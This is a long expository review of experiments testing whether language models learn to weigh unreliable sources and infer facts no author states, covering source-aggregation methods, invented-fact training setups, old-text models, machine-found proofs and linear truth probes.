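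Related reports should not always be counted as one, because newspapers that start from the same agency story may each check part of it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth if each is right 65% of the time. They are worth three if their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, about 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if they are exact copies. A more demanding version of the test would therefore include websites that copy only some of the time.

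These cases give the following accuracies over many test towns:

| Sources on each test town | Copying the best source | Majority vote | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine right 60% of the time | 60% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| One right 75%, four right 60% | 75% | 73.4% | 76.3% |
| Three right 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Five copies of one 60% report, two independent sources right 70% | 70% | 60% | 74.2% |

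When the sources are unequally reliable, the three methods usually give the same answer, so their accuracies are within three percentage points of each other. The experimenter should therefore look at the 20% of towns where the stronger source is one of two in the minority. In those towns, the majority vote is right 43% of the time and the ideal observer 57%.

### Statistical yardsticks

The ideal observer knows every source's reliability and who copies whom. A network has to infer both from the text, so statistical methods that do the same are a fairer comparison.

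Dawid and Skene's 1979 method is the standard choice. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) describes it as estimating each source's error rates by expectation–maximisation. The method can start by treating the majority answer to each question as provisionally true. It calculates how often each source matches these answers, then revises the answers by weighting the sources according to those rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

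In the example with one source at 75% and four at 60%, the first round would estimate the strong source's reliability at about 75% and each weak source's at about 70%. The weak sources' estimates are too high because each source's own answer counts towards the majority it is checked against. With enough towns, further rounds bring these estimates down towards 60%.

The original method estimates a separate error rate for every combination of true answer and given answer. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a simpler form that gives each source one reliability and spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers. It proves that three sources that do better or worse than chance are again enough to determine the reliabilities, though for yes/no questions the Register is still needed to resolve the label swap.

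Both forms assume that sources make mistakes independently, so they can go badly wrong when some sources are copies of others. Berti-Equille had 13 language-model agents answer 160 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Six of the agents ran on the same weak model, and each was right less than half the time. A majority vote of all 13 agents got 62.4% of the questions right, but Dawid and Skene's method got only 50.0%. The method counted the six agents' agreement as evidence that they were reliable, and it gave the same answer as most of them on 98.8% of the questions.

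Berti-Equille's method, BP-TD, groups agents that run on the same model or often give the same answer, and splits one vote among the members of each group. Each of the *k* sources in a group then contributes its likelihood ratio raised to the power 1/*k*. For the five websites that reprint one report, this gives (1.5^(1/5))⁵ = 1.5, which is the correct weight for a single report. BP-TD was right on 71.6% of the MMLU questions without being given any of the correct answers.

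The correction can reduce accuracy, because sources may also agree because they are right. When Berti-Equille simulated 13 independent agents of varying accuracy, Dawid and Skene's method was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the version of BP-TD that looks for frequent agreement. In tests on different subsets of the real agents, discounting the largest group generally helped when that group was weak, and often hurt when it was the strongest. Berti-Equille found no reliable way to tell these two situations apart without knowing some of the correct answers. With 20 correct answers, simply picking the most accurate agent worked better on three of the four sets of questions.

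A network trained on the invented towns could learn from the Register's answers, so it should do at least as well as these methods. If it only matches Dawid and Skene's method on the copied reports, it has learned to weight sources but not to detect that they depend on each other.

### The nearest published experiments

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to combine invented facts, several unreliable sources per question, reliabilities that the network must learn in training, and test questions for which no reliable source gives an answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came close in one respect, because their network had to learn the value of its sources from training. But each alias had only one definition, so the network had no rival definitions to compare.

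Of the recent studies, Shao and colleagues' has the best standard for judging a model's answers. Their prompts described two sources that each gave three reports about a yes/no fact, and stated how reliable the reports were and how far their errors were related, so every prompt has an exact correct probability. The researchers also tested an instruction to count each source only once, which is a mistake when the three reports are independent. Someone who followed that instruction but otherwise reasoned perfectly would have an average squared error of 0.044.

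Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 such cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, so their answers without it must have been very close to the correct probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 was less consistent. The instruction made its answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies, so without it, its answers about copies must have been far from correct.

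Some current models can evidently do the arithmetic of cross-checking when a prompt states all the numbers. But a model can solve a probability exercise like that without having learned from text which sources to trust. The invented towns would test whether it applies the same reasoning when it hasn't been told how reliable each source is.

Metales and colleagues tested copied reports in a more natural form, using articles from invented outlets that made false claims about invented people. Given one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. Given three identical reprints from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story did not significantly change either rate.

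Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to the note, but it did not simply count the story once. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after three reprints with the note, whereas counting the story once would have given the same rate in both cases. Part of the gap arose because the model had to answer "true" or "false". When it could also answer "unsure", it accepted 11% after one report and still none after the reprints with the note, which is much closer to counting the story once. The outlets had no track record, so no particular acceptance rate was correct.

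Training a model directly for the desired behaviour can also produce it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice, which reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) describes a Qwen model that learned to give up its answer when a source's stated reliability was high enough compared with the model's own confidence. Such a model might pass some of the tests above because it was taught the rule. To learn what next-token prediction teaches, an experimenter has to test the network before any training of that kind.

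### How to read the results

A direct imitator reproduces each source's answers under that source's name, but it is right about half the time on the test towns under the Register's name. An imitator with personas might copy the source whose record is most like the Register's. It would be right 75% of the time with the unequal sources, but it would have no good source to copy among the liars. With nine equal sources, a network that votes would do as well as the ideal observer, but it would be right about 22% of the time with the liars and 60% with the copies.

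Success on the unequal sources and the liars would be strong evidence against both imitation and voting, especially if the network's probabilities also matched the ideal ones. To pass the test with copies, the network would also need to represent which sources depend on each other. The formulas given earlier for the consensus model and the testimony model both assume that sources err independently, so a network that follows either one would count five copies as five separate witnesses.

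Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may be too small to combine nine stored statements or, if it has had chat training, may avoid judging sources. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) treats a model that declines to assess a reporter as assigning that reporter a reliability of one half, which gives the report no weight. Such a model would score near 50% even if it had learned every source's record. Running the prompt version of the experiment and testing larger networks would help narrow down the cause.

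Even a perfect score would not distinguish a testimony model from a consensus model. In these invented towns, what the sources tend to agree on is the same as what is true, so a consensus model that also tracked the liars and the copies would give the ideal answer in every case.

If the experimenter had called the coin toss for each town "the local rumour" instead of "the lead in the water", the thirty sources would be repeating a rumour with varying accuracy, and the Register would be repeating it perfectly. The documents would be identical, so the trained network would be too. No score on the test towns could show that the network's shared variable stands for lead rather than a rumour about lead. To distinguish the two, the experimenter needs anchors in the training text, and test questions where the sources agree on something false.

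## Testing whether a model can recover a truth that no author states

In the experiment with invented towns, some source had nearly always stated the right answer, so a network could do well by choosing among the answers it had read. That strategy fails on a question that no source has answered correctly, even if the sources agree with one another. A network that gets such a question right must have worked out the answer from other information.

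### A bridge that nobody has measured

Suppose the training text describes thousands of invented bridges. One document records that a walker took 10 minutes to cross one of them, and another records that she crossed it at 6 km/h. Together these imply that the bridge is 1 km long, though no document states its length.

A direct imitator has no length to repeat, so it gives the lengths that authors usually give for other bridges. The consensus model does no better. Nobody has answered the question about length, so its variable for that question keeps its starting probabilities. In a testimony model, the length also affects how long a walker takes to cross, so the time and speed are evidence about the length, and the model answers 1 km.

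An imitator and a consensus model would both pass this test with small additions. If the text shows engineers multiplying speeds by times, an imitator can learn to do the same under an engineer's name. A consensus model that also contains the multiplication rule can apply it to the time and the speed that everyone accepts. A right answer therefore rules out only networks that merely repeat their sources or take a vote among them. It shows that a network can derive something new, but not which authors it relies on, because no authors in the example disagree.

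### When every author gives the wrong length

Now suppose that several authors do state the length, and all of them say 2 km.

All three models answer 2 km under the name of any of those authors, so the experimenter has to ask under the name of a source that hasn't covered this bridge. The experimenter can use the Register again, which is always right, if the training text includes other bridges where it contradicts a mistake that all the authors make. A direct imitator then guesses, or answers 2 km if it copies similar authors. A consensus model also leans towards 2 km, because it can learn from the other bridges how often the Register disagrees with the consensus, but not on which bridges it disagrees. A testimony model can use the times and speeds to work out which bridges those are.

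A testimony model need not always answer 1 km. Someone may have misread the stopwatch, and many independent authors saying 2 km would be good evidence that they did. The experimenter therefore has to calculate an ideal answer for each bridge instead of assuming that the model should always give the inferred one.

Suppose a bridge is either 1 km or 2 km long, with even odds beforehand, and that the recorded time and speed point to the right length for 95% of bridges. Here they multiply the odds of 1 km by 19. Each independent author who is right 60% of the time and says 2 km then multiplies those odds by 2/3, and each one who is right 90% of the time multiplies them by 1/9. The ideal probability that the bridge is 1 km long is:

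| Authors who say 2 km | Independent, right 60% of the time | Copies of one report that is right 60% of the time | Independent, right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 93% | 93% | 68% |
| 3 | 85% | 93% | 3% |
| 7 | 53% | 93% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 43% | 93% | under 0.1% |
| 12 | 13% | 93% | under 0.1% |

Eight mediocre authors reporting independently are enough to make 2 km the better answer, but copies of one mediocre report are not, however many there are. A network that always gives the arithmetic result is as badly calibrated as one that always repeats the authors' figure.

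The choice of test bridges matters for the same reason. Three independent authors who are each right 60% of the time are all wrong about 6.4% of bridges. If the experimenter tests only those bridges, a network that ignores authors gets the best score. A fair test includes every bridge where the authors contradict the time and speed, whoever is right, and compares the network's probabilities with the ideal ones.

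### When the time and the speed come from different sources

The time and the speed are also claims made by sources, and those sources can differ in reliability. Suppose the crossing takes either 10 or 20 minutes, the walker's speed is either 3 or 6 km/h, and all four combinations are equally likely before either source reports. A source that is right 90% of the time reports 10 minutes, and a source that is right 70% of the time reports 6 km/h.

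The bridge is 1 km long if both sources are right, and also if both are wrong, because 20 minutes at 3 km/h covers the same distance. The probability that it is 1 km long is therefore 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The bridge is 0.5 km long if only the speed is wrong (probability 0.27) and 2 km long if only the time is wrong (probability 0.07).

If the source for the speed is instead 90% reliable and the source for the time 70%, the probability of 1 km stays at 0.66, but the other two probabilities swap, so 2 km now has 0.27 and 0.5 km has 0.07. A network that just multiplies the two numbers it has read would answer 1 km in both cases and get a perfect score on a test of accuracy. Only a network that has learned how far to trust each source would shift probability from 0.5 km to 2 km.

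A disagreement about the speed would change the best answer too. Suppose nobody disputes the 10 minutes, but a source that is right 90% of the time reports 6 km/h and one that is right 60% of the time reports 3 km/h. The odds that the speed is 6 km/h are 9 × 2/3 = 6, so there is an 86% probability that the bridge is 1 km long. If the two sources swap reports, a length of 0.5 km has that probability instead. The text doesn't state either length, and each speed has one vote, so a model couldn't find the best answer by copying or voting.

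A direct imitator again cannot give a length. But a consensus model with the multiplication rule would pass, because in this example the more reliable source also agrees more often with everyone else. To distinguish it from a testimony model, the experimenter still needs bridges whose length every author gets wrong.

### Naming a city from distances alone

Several published experiments resemble the example of the unmeasured bridge. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) describes further training GPT-3.5 on documents that gave only distances and directions between well-known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document connected the label to the name. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just pick a nearby one.

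When the researchers then asked which city the label stood for, the models named the right city 56% of the time, averaged over Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The models could also use the city's identity to answer a question about food, which none of the training documents mentioned. Asked what people eat in City 50337, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the right dish an average probability of 57%.

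In another task, each document recorded flips of a biased coin. A model had to combine at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. The probabilities that the models gave to the two biases favored the correct one in 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4, although their absolute accuracy was not high.

A network could conceivably do this by recalling the documents and combining them only when asked the question. Treutlein and colleagues tested a version of that by putting up to 200 of the documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that hadn't been trained on them, without letting it reason in writing. It did worse than the trained models and essentially failed on the cities. They conclude that the trained models probably learned the hidden value during training, which counts against the direct imitator.

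The data contained no unreliable sources. Treutlein and colleagues added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised, and this gave the model errors to average out. But no document named an author, and no author was wrong more often than another. The model found whatever place best fit the distances. If every distance had come from an atlas that put the city in the wrong country, the same process would have led to the wrong name.

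The task that most closely resembles learning from rival sources used two unnamed functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3". Each training document showed results from one function without indicating which. The models identified the right pair more often than the baseline, but performed poorly in absolute terms. Neither function gave false results, so the task included no unreliable source for the models to discount.

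A small change would make the city task a test of testimony. Two named surveyors could report distances for every hidden city, one measuring from the right place and the other from a place on a different continent. The text would also give the real names of twenty of the cities, which would show which surveyor is reliable. To name one of the other cities, such as City 50337, the model would then have to use the reliable surveyor's distances. Adding documents in which several authors call City 50337 Berlin would test whether the model can still infer the right name when the text states a wrong one, as with the bridge that everyone calls 2 km long.

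GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where the researchers compared them. Both models are old, and current models may well do better still, but a higher score on the original tasks would not show that they weigh sources.

### Facts divided among experts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set up questions that can be answered only by combining facts from two different authors. They invented about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected them by about 54,500 facts, and divided the facts by subject among artificial experts. One expert might know who wrote a film and another might know which award that writer won, but neither has both facts needed to work out which award the film's writer won.

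The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 examples of two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps, to teach the model the form of the question. The model then correctly answered 34% of the two-step questions that no single expert could answer. A shortcut that skips the first step and gives the most common answer of the right kind would score 20%. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty was in combining them.

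They also explain when a network should learn to combine facts. A network that memorises two-step answers has to store every example, while one that combines single facts has to store only those facts and a method for combining them, which has a fixed size. Combining is the simpler solution once the examples outnumber the facts by enough to offset the size of the method. This experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so combining was simpler unless the method is very large, yet the network combined facts correctly only about a third of the time. Their argument assumes a learner that always finds the simplest solution, which real networks may not do. This also weakens the compression argument, since a shorter description of the text may exist without the network finding it.

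Varying the wording of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the network write down the intermediate answer, in this case the name of the film's writer, raised it to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that this makes the problem easier. Once the name is written down, each step requires only an answer that some expert stated, and the network only has to pick the right expert's answer.

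In the researchers' other experiments, the experts held false beliefs, and the network outperformed them because it averaged out their errors or because they wrote more about subjects they knew. At least one expert usually had the right answer, though. For the two-step questions, the researchers had the experts write only true statements, and the sample paragraphs don't name an author. An experimenter could reintroduce errors by having two named experts disagree about who wrote the film. The award the network gives as its answer would then depend on which expert it relied on.

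### Models trained only on old text

Experimenters can avoid inventing facts by training a network only on text from before a certain date. Writers at that time may all have been wrong about something that later measurements settled, so the experimenters know an answer that the training text lacks.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Carlson's 1942 xerography patent. So far they have reported a much simpler test, in which models of this kind saw a few short Python programs and had 100 attempts to write each new one.

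All the correct programs were either one simple line or a slight change to an example. One prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model changed a plus to a minus to write the function that reverses it. Nobody had written Python before 1931, so the model did produce something that no author in its training text had stated. However, it worked from correct examples and had no false testimony to overcome.

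Other developers have added training that makes the results harder to interpret. Hla's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, was first trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. It was then trained further on physics texts and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of for predicting text. If such a model rediscovered something, the reinforcement learning might be the reason.

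Some text written after the cut-off also gets into the training data. Levine and colleagues found that their model knew about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because some documents were misdated or had modern introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that even a correct answer about an event before the cut-off could come from a modern account in the training text. For the bridge that everyone calls 2 km long, this would be like including the tape measurement in the text, where the network could learn it and repeat it.

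Researchers look for leaks by measuring a model's surprise at descriptions of events from each year, but this doesn't reveal a sharp cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, reports that surprise rises gradually, starting before 1840 because the court chronicles that make up most of the later training material end in 1820. Telling a modern model to behave as if it lived in the past is no substitute, because this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

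The larger difficulty is saying what the right answer would have been at the time. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at the same company, argues that language models can't make such leaps. According to the summary of his argument in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Newton's physics had passed extremely precise tests. Astronomers attributed the one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, to a hidden planet called Vulcan.

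If Zahavy is right about the history, a reader who weighed the evidence of 1911 perfectly might have sided with the astronomers, so a model that failed to find general relativity could still be weighing testimony well. Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the most plausible explanation from a set of known candidates, and the bridge requires only that. The best questions for a model trained on old text would be of that kind, where the existing records already favoured an answer that writers at the time rejected or never worked out.

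### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics provides the clearest cases of models stating truths that no author had stated. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing such problems, chose them as significant and difficult. Nobody had solved any of them as of August 2026, so a model whose training text ends earlier cannot have read a solution.

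A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. In the official run, five models each had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and various set-ups, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

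By 29 October 2026, the number had grown to 17, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions come from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. None of the models that Epoch AI had evaluated had a published knowledge cut-off later than June 2026, which is before the first solution.

Because Epoch AI's list is fixed, every failure on it counts, whereas companies choose which results to announce. In August, OpenAI presented ten mathematical results from Astra with proofs in Lean. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the company acknowledged that it had also tried other major problems without success, but did not say how many. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that none of the ten results had gone through peer review, and that a mathematician still has to confirm that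 each formal statement matches the original problem.

These results refute the claim that a language model can state only what some author has already stated. Joshi and colleagues expected truthfulness to fail where the training text holds no true statement. That expectation doesn't hold for these models in mathematics, but it concerned the imitation of text, and developers also reward current models during training for answers that a program can check. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on what anyone has written, so a model trained on thousands of such verdicts has learned from more than testimony.

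But the proofs don't show that the models weigh testimony. Epoch AI gave them an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, some of which presumably contain mistakes. If a model builds on a false theorem from one of them, Lean rejects the proof regardless of the author's reputation. The model can find usable results by trying them out, without estimating how reliable any author is.

Another result that Epoch AI describes shows how much Lean reduces the need for trust. An OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Erdős about unit distances with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. The proof cited a deep theorem, as mathematicians usually do, and so depended on other people's work being right. Nobody had yet put that theorem into Lean, so the later Lean version had to prove it from scratch, which is the main reason it took 1.2 million lines.

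iXBT's *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian press report, describes a test in which Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The physicists who wrote the test at first marked several of its correct answers as errors, then found mistakes in their own solutions. As with the bridge that every author calls 2 km long, the only written answers to those problems were wrong. But because the problems were unpublished, the model had presumably never seen those answers and didn't have to decide against them.

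The case also illustrates why testers need something better than experts' answers to score against. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests and found only 12 genuine physics errors by the models. Testers who treat the experts' answers as the truth will mark a model down when it disagrees with the experts and is right.

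### Whether the model only predicts an ideal author

Even if a network passes every version of the bridge test, a sceptic could say that it is only predicting an author, as it was trained to do. This author would be an ideal one, who has read all the documents, multiplies correctly and trusts the right sources. No such person wrote any of the training text, but a network that has learned how careful authors differ from careless ones could extrapolate to an author slightly more careful than any real one.

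If an "ideal" author is one who believes whatever the evidence supports, a network can predict her answer only by working out what the evidence supports. In the bridge example, two sources disagree about the walker's speed. To predict that she will say the bridge is 1 km long, and that she would say 0.5 km if the sources had swapped reports, the network needs an estimate of each source's reliability, a probability for each speed, and the rule that connects speed to length. These are the components of a testimony model. Treating the result as a prediction about an author adds a step to the calculation but doesn't change the answer.

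The objection is stronger if the ideal author is only the best kind of author in the training text. Those authors share some bad habits, and a network that extends their way of working will also extend their mistakes. Such a network would resemble Christiano and colleagues' human simulator.

An experimenter could test for this. Suppose people walk more slowly on bridges than on roads, so every engineer who multiplies a walker's usual speed by the crossing time overestimates the bridge's length by 20%. The text also includes tape measurements of a few hundred bridges, but no author has compared them with the engineers' figures. For a bridge without a tape measurement, the engineers' method gives 1.2 km. A network that predicts the best engineer's answer outputs 1.2 km, while one that uses the tape measurements as evidence about the method outputs 1 km.

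The sceptic might reply that an ideal engineer would have noticed the discrepancy and corrected for it. She probably would have, but this reply again relies on an ideal author who believes what the evidence supports. To predict what she would write, the network has to make the comparison that no real engineer made.

Krestnikov's networks extended a consistent false rule to new problems about as readily as the correct method. This gives some reason to expect a network that has only learned to predict text to answer 1.2 km. However, his training text had no measurements that could have exposed the false rule, whereas the bridge example would include such measurements, made with a tape.

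The sceptic has a stronger case when a model writes out its derivation. Abreu and colleagues' two-step questions show that a model can reach a conclusion no author stated by combining steps that authors did state, and imitation might account for each step. A correct answer about the unmeasured bridge is therefore weak evidence against the sceptic, especially if the model reasons in writing. The engineers' shared mistake is a better test, because no author in the text took the step that corrects it.

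## Looking for truth inside the model

Researchers can examine a network's internal state as well as test its answers. If the network works like a testimony model, its internal state should contain a fact variable for each question. Most published searches have looked for a broader feature that separates true statements from false ones on any subject.

### What a probe measures

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates in steps called layers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. To build a linear probe, researchers feed the model statements they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the numbers at the last token. They fit a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high after true statements and low after false ones. The weights define a direction in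 the space of possible lists. If that direction also separates true from false statements on new subjects, researchers call it a *truth direction*.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A probe that ranks every true statement above every false one gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0.

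A high score doesn't show what the direction represents. Paris is in France, nearly everyone who mentions it says so, and a careful encyclopedia says so too. A network could therefore separate true statements from false ones by tracking what people commonly say, what a trusted author would say, or what is true. To find out which it tracks, researchers need to test it on statements where these differ.

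*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers choose the labels, so a probe can capture their choices instead of anything the network has learned. It also notes that a probe's score is a distance from a dividing plane, not a calibrated probability. A testimony model given three newspapers' reports of lead should hold a value equivalent to 77%, and a probe that only sorts statements into two groups can't confirm that.

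Nor is it enough to find the true answer inside the network, since Joshi and colleagues' network held the false one as well.

### Searching without labels

One early method tried to avoid human labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, reasoned that truth obeys logic: if "yes" is the right answer to a question, "no" is wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives the network each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no". It then looks for a direction that assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with the lowest total penalty:

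penalty = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the method from assigning 0.5 to everything. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy on that model did not fall. So the network's state held information that was missing from its answers. Label swapping is possible here too, because the penalty stays the same when "true" and "false" are exchanged, and Burns and colleagues scored whichever labelling did better.

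*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the penalty does not single out knowledge. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the penalty are then zero for every question. A probe that tracked what most people believe would also make both terms zero, because people who say the answer is "yes" also deny that it is "no".

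They also showed that the method finds such features in practice. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and ended each prompt with a random choice of "Banana" or "Shed". The method's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another version, the prompt included the opinion of Alice, described as an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that these probes may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the answer that followed.

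A third experiment is harder to explain that way. In the examples, Alice correctly answered questions about the topic of a text, except that she always gave the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text, but when it was about a company, almost half the probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given.

These models are old, but the proof applies to networks of any size. Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency rules to have the same problem, because features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people help predict text, and those beliefs are often consistent too. A direct imitator that tracks personas would have many such features but no fact variable.

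### How a truth direction can arise

Ravfogel and colleagues built a small artificial world to find out why networks develop truth directions. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. An example would be "Capital of France, Paris, capital of Italy, Rome", with each phrase counted as a single token. Every subject has exactly one correct attribute.

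One hidden bit applies to the whole sequence. With probability ρ, the bit is "true" and both attributes are correct. Otherwise it is "false", and the generator draws both attributes uniformly at random from the full list. Under this uniform corruption, the errors follow no pattern.

The bit helps the network predict the last token. Without it, the network must always give the second subject's correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the rest over the list. If the network uses the bit, it can raise that probability close to 1 when the first attribute is correct, and spread its prediction over the whole list when the first attribute is wrong. When the list is long, this reduces the loss on the last token by H(ρ), the same function that gave the loss on an assertion from a source with reliability ρ. The reduction is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when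 99% are.

The network must first detect whether an attribute fits its subject. In the one-layer network that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse, each token adds and subtracts codes in the state that the network uses for its next prediction. "Capital of France" subtracts its own code and adds the code for the attribute the network has memorised, "Paris". The token "Paris" subtracts its own code and adds the code for the subject it belongs to. When the two occur together, the codes cancel. If "Rome" follows "capital of France" instead, the codes for "capital of France" and "Rome" remain with a minus sign, and those for "capital of Italy" and "Paris" remain with a plus sign. If all the codes have length 1 and equal weights, the squared length of what remains is 4 after a false pair and 0 after a true one.

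*Layer normalisation*, a standard component, then rescales the state to a fixed length. After a false pair, the leftovers take up part of that length, so the signal for the second subject's attribute is weaker than after a true pair and the prediction is less confident. The rescaling also affects whatever the states have in common, which lets a linear probe separate true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could do this at the first attribute in this network.

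In the main training run, 99% of the sequences were true. The network memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches of training data, but the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, both true or both false, went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for signs of the same incentive outside the artificial world. In 2,913 news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. Llama 3 8B assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal state along the direction from false to true tended to raise that probability again.

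But in the artificial world, the correct attribute is also the most frequent one, and Ravfogel and colleagues say that this is what "truth" means there. Because the corruption is uniform, the correct attribute remains the most frequent even if most sequences are false. With 512 attributes and only 10% of sequences true, a subject's correct attribute follows it 10.2% of the time, while each wrong attribute does so less than 0.2% of the time. The network may therefore have learned to recognise the most frequent answer, as a consensus model would.

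Real misconceptions are not scattered like this. If most authors attached the same wrong attribute to a subject, the mechanism would memorise it. The codes would then cancel when the error appeared and leave leftovers when the correct attribute appeared. This is a realistic worry because Krestnikov's networks favoured right answers over random errors but not over one consistent false rule.

### Where truth directions hold and fail

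The best evidence for truth directions is that they work on subjects other than the ones used to find them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that use only a statement's wording. Probes trained on size comparisons classified about 97% of Spanish-to-English translations correctly, compared with 49% for wording alone. But when trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the probe was right 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe had evidently learned something that reverses when the wording does.

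Negation causes a similar reversal. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a direction in a small Qwen model that separated ordinary true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.981 but scored 0.079 on statements containing "not". A direction computed from both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trace the reversal to the early layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An early-layer probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", while probes in the middle layers handled both. The early-layer probe would fail this way if it detected only whether a city and a country usually occur together, so good accuracy at a single layer can reflect that association rather than truth.

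Truth directions also work less well when the network has to compute the answer. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. On these statements, a probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57, close to guessing, while a probe trained on the five-city statements themselves scored 0.82. The network therefore represented some of the information, but along a different direction. A network also has to work out the length of a bridge that nobody has measured, so a direction found with familiar facts may not reveal whether it has done so. Poulis and colleagues tested models with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

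*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that the directions for different tasks are nearly at right angles, and attributes probes' failure to transfer to this. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) caution against relying on ordinary angles, because a network's states vary along relatively few dimensions and the thousands of others add noise to the angle without affecting what a probe does. When they weighted each dimension by how much the states vary along it, the similarity between two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data, compared with 56% for the unweighted similarity.

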